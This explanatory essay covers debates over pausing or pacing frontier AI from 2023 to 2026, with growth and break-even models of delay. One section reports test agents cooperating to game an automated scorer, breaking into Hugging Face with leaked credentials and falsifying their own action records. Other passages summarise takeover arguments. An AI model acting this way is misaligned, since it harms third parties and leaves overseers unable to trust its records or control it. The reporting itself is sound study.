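# Can AI be stopped or delayed? Pauses in research and release, open research, and the disclosure of machines

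## What does it mean to stop or delay AI?

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, legislators and company heads have argued over whether the development of artificial intelligence (AI) should pause, slow down, or wait at certain points for a safety test. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies make them, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind. The dispute does not cover spam filters, medical image readers and most other everyday uses of AI.

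A frontier model goes through many stages between the first experiments and public use, and stopping one stage leaves others running. People who want "a pause" can therefore want very different things. One may want to end large training runs, while another would let training continue but keep the resulting models off the market.

### The life of a frontier model

Staff begin with research, testing designs, data and training methods on small models, where a failed idea costs little. Once they find a combination that works, the company commits its chips to the main training run. In that run, a program has the model predict each next piece of a vast collection of text and other data, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. Most of the expense is compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in operations. Training a model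 such as OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months, according to *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology.

After the main training run, the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, and further training makes it a better one. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Testing continues throughout and increases towards the end. Employees, and sometimes outside examiners, measure what the model can do, try to make it misbehave, and check whether the safeguards hold.

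Then the company's own staff start to work with the model. Deployment means putting a trained system to use, inside or outside the company that made it, so this internal use already counts as deployment, though the public has seen nothing yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal use as a separate stage between research and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. When it goes to staff, it leaves its sealed environment and can reach the internet and the company's chat messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk. Staff can also use the new model for AI research, helping to build its successor. If AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same, the result is recursive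 self-improvement.

Releasing a model means letting people outside its developer use it. Release may start with selected customers. OpenAI, for instance, reserves some of its strongest cyber-defence and life-science abilities for experts it has vetted. At public release anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, and OpenAI publishes its test results in a document called a system card. The company still runs the model on machines it controls and can add safeguards or withdraw it. Some developers go further and offer open weights, trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall those copies. Weights can also leak against a developer's will. In early March 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a language model to which Meta had restricted access, and the Future of Life Institute noted that in mid-April Meta still did not know who had done it.

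A stop could fall at any of these stages.

| Stage | What a stop here would halt | What it would leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Experiments with new designs and methods | Use and sale of every model already trained |
| Main training run | New and larger base models | Research, further training of existing models, all use |
| Further training | Gains in skill from reinforcement learning | Small experiments, testing, use of finished models |
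| Testing | A model's move to staff or customers until it passes | Training of its successor |
| Internal use | Staff work with the new model, including AI research | Work with older models, research by people |
| Limited release | Access for selected customers | Internal use and everything before it |
| Public release | Access for everyone else | Internal use, selected customers, training of successors |
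| Open weights | New downloads | The developer's own service, copies people already hold |

Stopping AI at an early stage, such as research, does nothing about harm from products already on sale. Stopping it at a late stage, such as release, does little to slow the work inside the company, and this limitation matters more as models do more of the research.

Real stops tend to be narrower than those in the table. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*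 (2026). During that time, customers could use the model, and the company could use it internally for other work.

### Bans, pauses, pacing and release gates

Stops also differ in how they end. A ban has no planned end, while a pause ends on a set date or when somebody meets a stated condition. A pause with a set date ends even if nobody has used the time well, but one that depends on a condition may last for years or never end.

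Pacing means slowing the rate at which models improve without stopping work on them. For example, companies might agree to limit the yearly growth of training compute. The word became common after *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They said the world lacks the tools for a deliberate slowdown and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

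A release gate is a rule that a system may not be released until it has passed a required test or review. The delay has no set length and can range from nothing, if the model passes at once, to permanent, if it never passes. Staff may still use an unreleased model internally unless another rule forbids it. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the higher "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This gate would apply during training, so a company could fail it long before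 it had anything to release.

### The letter of March 2023

The best-known proposal for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of compute for the most advanced ones. The signatories quoted this statement and argued that that point was now.

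The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 was narrower than many people thought. It would have applied only to training, and only to the largest runs, which very few companies could afford. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute did not want to halt AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have stayed available.

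The institute conceded that "more powerful than GPT-4" is a vague line, but argued that the compute used in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. *Policymaking in the Pause*, which the institute published three weeks after the letter, included an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about 700 percent more compute than the next largest model, Minerva. If that is right, a rival could have used several times Minerva's compute and stayed under the line. The pause would have restricted OpenAI first and given its rivals room to close the gap. The institute thought six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It may have been right, but its argument weakens the longer a pause runs past that minimum.

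During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit the protocols. Meanwhile developers would help policymakers to create regulators for AI, track capable systems and large pools of compute, set up auditing and certification, settle who is liable for harm, and fund safety research. The policy paper turned this programme into seven recommendations. Under one, a company would have to complete a risk assessment before it got access to large amounts of specialised compute, which would catch a dangerous model before it was built. Under another, accredited outside auditors would have to certify a high-risk system before anyone deployed it.

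The institute admitted that the recommendations might not be fully achievable in six months, but argued that a pause would at least "hold the moving target still" while legislators worked. That leaves some doubt about when the pause was meant to end, which would have mattered to a company deciding whether to join. The letter set a minimum length, while the policy paper described a pause lasting until laboratories had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which could have taken years.

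The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who are among the most prominent researchers in the field, and others. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total reached 27,565 by early May and passed 30,000 by September. Some early signatures were fake, because the letter spread on social media before the institute was ready and people added others' names as a malicious joke or worse. A few genuine signatories had reservations about parts of the letter. The institute's sample of the most prominent signatories includes many professors and three DeepMind researchers, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Three years later, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed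 *Pacing the Frontier*.

No pause followed. Six months on, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead", but credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. The institute's own review of those six months, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), pointed to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls showing widespread concern. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the letter. ChatGPT had been public for almost four months when it appeared, and politicians might well have held the same hearings without the letter. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed it, pointed out that no new laws had passed.

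The demands also changed. In the week of the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, a demand aimed at release rather than training. By September 2023 the institute itself was recommending licences for deployment, granted only to developers who proved their systems safe, and registration of large accumulations of compute. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds human ability until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This prohibition is a pause because it has conditions for lifting it, but both conditions are hard to measure, so it could last as long as a ban.

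### Calls and pauses, 2023 to 2026

The institute published its letter in March 2023, and LAION, a German non-profit, petitioned for open research the same spring. The Statement on Superintelligence followed in 2025. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and OpenAI paused training in August, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which White covered in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. By that month more than 60 organisations and experts had also called for a global moratorium, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October. In November the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training, as Constantin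 (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the proposal that Constantin (2026) covered in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

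## Why do people want AI slowed or stopped?

Campaigners who want a ban and executives who want somewhat slower progress mostly start from the same argument. It has three premises:

1. The abilities of AI systems are growing faster than people's means of understanding and controlling them.
2. Some of the failures that could follow would be permanent.
3. If developers slowed down, people would use the extra time to close the gap.

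If all three premises are true, a delay makes a permanent disaster less likely, though its drawbacks might still outweigh that benefit. There is a fair amount of evidence for the first. The second rests mostly on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet, and the third is a prediction about how companies and governments would behave.

### How fast are models improving?

Until the autumn of 2026, most of what outsiders knew about progress inside the AI companies came from the companies themselves. That August, Anthropic let in METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. For eleven weeks METR's staff studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training metrics, and figures on compute and staffing. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic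 in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR found that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

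Brinsa (2026) describes how METR got its figure in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public part of the analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR plotted the models' scores over time, dating unreleased models from the day most employees could use them, and found that the slope after October 2025 was about 1.9 times the slope before. The unreleased models matter because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, with public models alone one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then continued at the old rate.

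The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. These estimates cover only tasks that a program or another model can grade, so progress on messier work may be slower. The public numbers are fairly good evidence that progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence that it is now twice as fast.

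METR's confidence in the higher figure rests partly on evidence that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to verify. There are still some reasons to trust METR. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models. According to Mowshowitz, its team also had not expected a substantial acceleration.

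The cause of the acceleration matters more to the case for delay than its exact size. Growth that comes from buying more chips slows when the money runs out. If better models are themselves speeding up research, each generation can shorten the wait for the next. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It subjectively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. An ordinary technical advance can also cause acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

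Doubling the growth rate of a model's ability implies a much larger change in the researchers' own work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, calculated this from METR's public findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each supplied half of the old growth and compute keeps growing as before, the contribution from algorithms must rise from half of the old total to one and a half times it, which is three times its old rate. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of the old growth, their contribution must rise to 2.5 times its old rate.

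Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need compute. If labour and compute matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour)

A two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms would then need four to nine times as much labour. Cotra puts today's figure higher, at perhaps ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls on the company's chat system that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and since both estimates are rough, their similarity does not prove much. But the calculation explains how staff could feel ten times as productive while the models improve only twice as fast.

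METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That forecast depends mostly on the compounding, which is uncertain because progress gets harder as the easy ideas are used up.

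### Is control falling behind?

The first premise compares how fast AI is improving with how fast people are learning to understand and control it. METR measured only AI's improvement. Nobody has an index of how well people understand or control AI, and the evidence on that is more piecemeal. AI might also speed up safety research.

Some of the support for slowing AI comes from people who build it. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

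Anthropic's risk reporting also suggests a lag. In its public report of August 2026, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company will have trouble acting on a warning in time if it cannot tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

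The most vivid evidence is an incident at OpenAI that July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account.

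On 8 July OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and others on an unreleased, highly persistent model. Each agent had to attack a practice program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. It had mistakenly given some of them tasks with no solution.

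Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat and came across traces of other agents. One set up a message board. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had a way to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any improperly obtained code, so much of the board's activity went into fooling the scorer. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments to help the group, even though these were likely to ruin their own scores.

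The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Stealing answers seems to have been a lesser motive. On 10 July one agent found working login details exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 took part. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. At least one agent realised that another was behaving maliciously and decided not to take part. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the runs had ended and the attack had revealed little about the scorer.

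At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset also showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer and never about deceiving people, but human overseers depend on the same records.

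The setting was odd, which affects how much this should count for. OpenAI had told agents to hack things, given some of them a goal they could not reach, and scored them automatically. A customer's coding assistant works under very different conditions. The investigation also had limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators reported that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US crash investigators get.

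Even with those reservations, the incident is good evidence for the first premise. OpenAI failed to isolate the agents, and recognizing that the attack was wrong did not stop most of them. Together they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think single agents of similar ability probably could not have. A developer that tests agents one at a time may therefore underestimate what a large group can do.

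### Failures that nobody can undo

Hugging Face recovered. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He fears a group of agents with the same misalignment and greater abilities. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a worry rather than a finding. Even if he is right, such a botnet would be extremely expensive but not necessarily permanent.

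Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest claim that the harm would be permanent, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train models rather than designing them by hand, so they cannot write in the goals they want, and training may produce quite different ones. A system far more capable than people, with goals of its own, would have reason to stop anyone from correcting it and would be able to do so. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first serious failure here would kill everyone, so safety methods would have to work on the first real attempt.

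The case for slowing AI depends heavily on how suddenly AI systems become impossible for people to correct. If dangerous abilities arrive gradually, smaller failures should come first, and developers can learn from them. The Hugging Face attack fits this hopeful picture fairly well, since it exposed a serious problem while the agents were still too weak to do great harm. But a warning only helps if people have time to act on it. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If models are improving twice as fast as before, the time between a warning and a system capable of the harm could be about half as long.

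Some more ordinary failures are also permanent, such as the spread of a dangerous model's weights. So it seems safe to assume that some failures can't be undone, and people mainly disagree about how likely the worst ones are, which nobody has measured. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at even a few percent has a strong reason to want a delay, while someone who thinks the extinction scenario is confused has hardly any.

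### What would people do with the time?

In January 2026, Amodei still called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. By September he was asking the industry to slow down. His reasons were the acceleration in AI progress since about that summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

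In Amodei's view, the pause that people asked for in 2023 "made little sense" at the time, because nobody had a good answer to what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying alignment on them, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can examine the misbehaviour and test remedies. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spent them on alignment.

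The people who wanted a pause in 2023 had published an answer to his question at the time. The Future of Life Institute's programme for the pause was largely to build institutions, such as regulators and auditors, and governments can set up an auditing regime before any model is capable of deception. Yudkowsky gave a different answer in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He thought six months was far too short. Getting from the first ideas about AI to the models of that day had taken sixty-odd years, and he suggested that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long, in which case 2023 was not too early to begin.

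I think Amodei is right about work that requires newer models, since nobody could have studied the conduct of 1,200 cooperating agents on GPT-4. But I think the institute is right about the tools for pacing AI deliberately. *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei signed in July 2026, states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do this. The institute had wanted governments and laboratories to begin on tools of that sort three years earlier.

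The same history counts against the third premise. Three years passed between the letter and the statement, and nobody needed a pause to write rules or train auditors in that time. Governments did so little with those years that it is not obvious they would do more with another one or two. Companies could use a slowdown to work on products. Amodei's plan tries to address this by starting with embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside each company with employee-like access and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed to having them whether or not its rivals do. After that, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments.

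### Who wants a ban, a pause or pacing

People who accept all three premises can still want quite different things, mainly because they disagree about how much time the safety work needs.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on work towards superintelligence. They see no prospect that current methods will make it safe, so they think a delay of a year or two would not help much. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 also calls for a prohibition, but a conditional one. Its backers are more varied, and include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Their concerns range from lost jobs and civil liberties to national security and human extinction. Someone can sign it without accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's account of how a superintelligence would behave.

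In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, David Krueger (2026) wants governments to impose an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" on AI development. Krueger teaches AI at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a non-profit that informs the public about AI risks. Krueger points to a run of cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 and to experts' warnings that a similar crisis in biosecurity could follow. Krueger also argues that AI is not inevitable, because it depends on enormous investment in very sophisticated chips, which governments can control. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development.

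Most supporters of pacing work for the companies that would have to slow down. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include chief scientists or research heads at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a vice-president for AI safety at Google. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked for the means to coordinate a slowdown.

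The signatories hold a wide range of opinions. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that the world must coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously of a "possible need" for coordination, and wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the US government got involved. The text they signed says only that society "may need the option to buy time". Pachocki goes further, hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

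Pacing is also the demand that suits the companies best. Amodei writes that if pacing were coordinated, developers would have time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage, and the United States would keep its lead. A campaigner for a ban will see self-interest in that, but the same benefits would make companies more likely to agree to pacing. They are much less likely to agree to what Krueger or Yudkowsky want.

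## What would delay cost, and could it backfire?

Even people who want to slow AI worry about doing it badly. Shengjia Zhao signed *Pacing the Frontier* but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Opponents argue that a delay would lead to more deaths, deprive safety researchers of the models they need to study, end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and give too much power to a few companies or to the state.

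### Benefits that arrive late

Within weeks of the 2023 letter, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it in a joint broadcast titled *Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea*. Ng expected better models to help people in education and health care. Both wanted governments to regulate products rather than research.

The objection to delay is strongest in medicine. Amodei trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of these benefits, though he wants developers to slow down.

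The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the boldest version of the argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a chance *x* of killing everybody, then raises life expectancy if

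(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. But the alternative in this sum is never building superintelligence at all, and most people who want a delay are not asking for that.

A halt to frontier training would also leave today's models in use, so patients would lose only the extra help that better models would have given. So far that help is mostly a promise. In August 2026, Amodei said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

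Slow clinical trials do not by themselves make delaying AI less harmful. Bostrom cites them as a reason not to expect AI systems just short of human level to lower death rates quickly. But if a trial takes eight years, a drug discovered a year later still reaches patients a year later. Slow trials reduce the harm from delay only where new drugs would have waited in a queue for trials anyway.

Delay would hurt some people more than others. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, and in *Full speed ahead* (2026) he calls Bostrom's position abhorrent under present circumstances.

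### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built two simple models to find out what determines how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In the first model, using AI for *T* years multiplies consumption per person by e^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate. Humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. To maximise expected welfare, society should keep using AI as long as

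value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < *g* ÷ *δ*

In the United States, a year of life is usually valued at around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Jones assumes that AI brings growth of 10 percent a year at a 1 percent yearly risk, a ratio of 10. Society should therefore carry on until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

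How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already have plenty. Economists measure this with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and society should run the AI for 40 years. That makes people 55 times richer but carries a one in three risk of extinction. If gamma is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and have faced a 4 percent risk of extinction.

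With a yearly risk of 2 percent instead of 1, the right side drops to 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, rather than use it for forty years. The answer is therefore very sensitive to the yearly risk, which nobody knows, and Jones says plainly that both risk figures are made up.

In the second model, the whole risk of extinction comes at once, when society adopts AI, and AI may also make people live longer. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people would die each year. Jones calculated the highest risk worth accepting if AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and in the extreme case where it makes consumption infinite overnight.

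| Gamma | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The case for speed depends much more on medicine than on wealth. When gamma is 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth adds little and justifies little risk. Longer life can justify more risk because the gain and the potential loss are both measured in years of life. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the acceptable risk from about 5 percent to 29 percent when gamma is 2.

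Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the infinite-consumption case with gamma at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not improve health, because there is more future to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because later generations live longer too.

These limits are of little use in judging a temporary delay, because both models leave out the option of waiting while AI becomes safer. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be the best choice as long as the risk can still come down. Someone who would accept a 29 percent risk rather than go without AI for ever should still be willing to wait for the risk to fall from 20 percent to 10, if the wait is short enough. In *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (2024), Tom Houlden added a pause to the model. He later found an error in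 the code. In the corrected version, pausing is the better choice in some cases where it was not in the original.

### A break-even case for one year

A simpler sum fits the question of a delay better. Its figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that a year's delay costs 6 million lives, roughly a tenth of all the deaths in a year, and that 8 billion people are alive. Counting only them, the delay pays if

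cut in the risk of extinction > 6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

If AI would eventually prevent 6 million deaths a year, and a delay pushes everything back by a year, 6 million more people would die in total, though not necessarily during the delay. The total is the same whenever the benefits begin.

| Change to the assumptions | Cut in risk at which a year's delay breaks even |
|---|---|
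| None (6 million lives, 8 billion people) | 0.075 points |
| Delay costs 1 million lives | 0.0125 points |
| Delay costs 62 million lives, every death in a year | 0.78 points |
| Count years of life: 10 for each life saved, 40 for each person killed by extinction | 0.019 points |
| Count 80 billion future people as well | 0.007 points |

All of these thresholds are below one percentage point, but whether a delay could reach them depends on the size of the initial risk. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, a year's delay has to remove only 0.75 percent of that risk to reach 0.075 points. At 1 percent it has to remove 7.5 percent of the risk, and at 0.1 percent it has to remove 75 percent. If the risk is below 0.075 percent, even eliminating it would not justify a year's delay on these terms. The calculation also leaves out poverty, ordinary economic losses, and any new danger that the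 delay itself creates.

LeCun told Fortune he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He gave his reasons in Seoul that month (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Outside mathematics and software development, he said, today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know. He added that AI improves gradually, in one field after another, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. But software is a large exception, because AI companies use AI's software skills to speed up their own research, and the agents used the same skills against Hugging Face.

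Bostrom also calculated how long to wait before launching if safety work steadily lowers the risk. When the risk starts low, it is usually best to launch at once. When it starts higher, the best delay is typically less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety work is slow. But his assumptions make waiting look worse than it is. He gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which in a world of 8 billion means 200 million deaths a year. That is about three times his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year.

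Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected readers to quote the result as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not defend this narrow view as the correct one, but that it might be part of a more plausible view.

### Safety research without new models

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, makes the fullest case against the original proposal. Belrose argues that researchers make AI safe the way engineers make anything safe, by building it, seeing what goes wrong, and fixing it. A pause would disrupt this process by leaving researchers with only GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

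Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020 as a kind of natural experiment. Safety researchers had no general-purpose model to test, so they wrote theory and ran toy experiments, and Belrose thinks most of that work achieved very little. A pause could bring those conditions back. It might also be hard to halt work on capabilities without halting work on alignment, since training on human feedback makes a model both safer and more useful.

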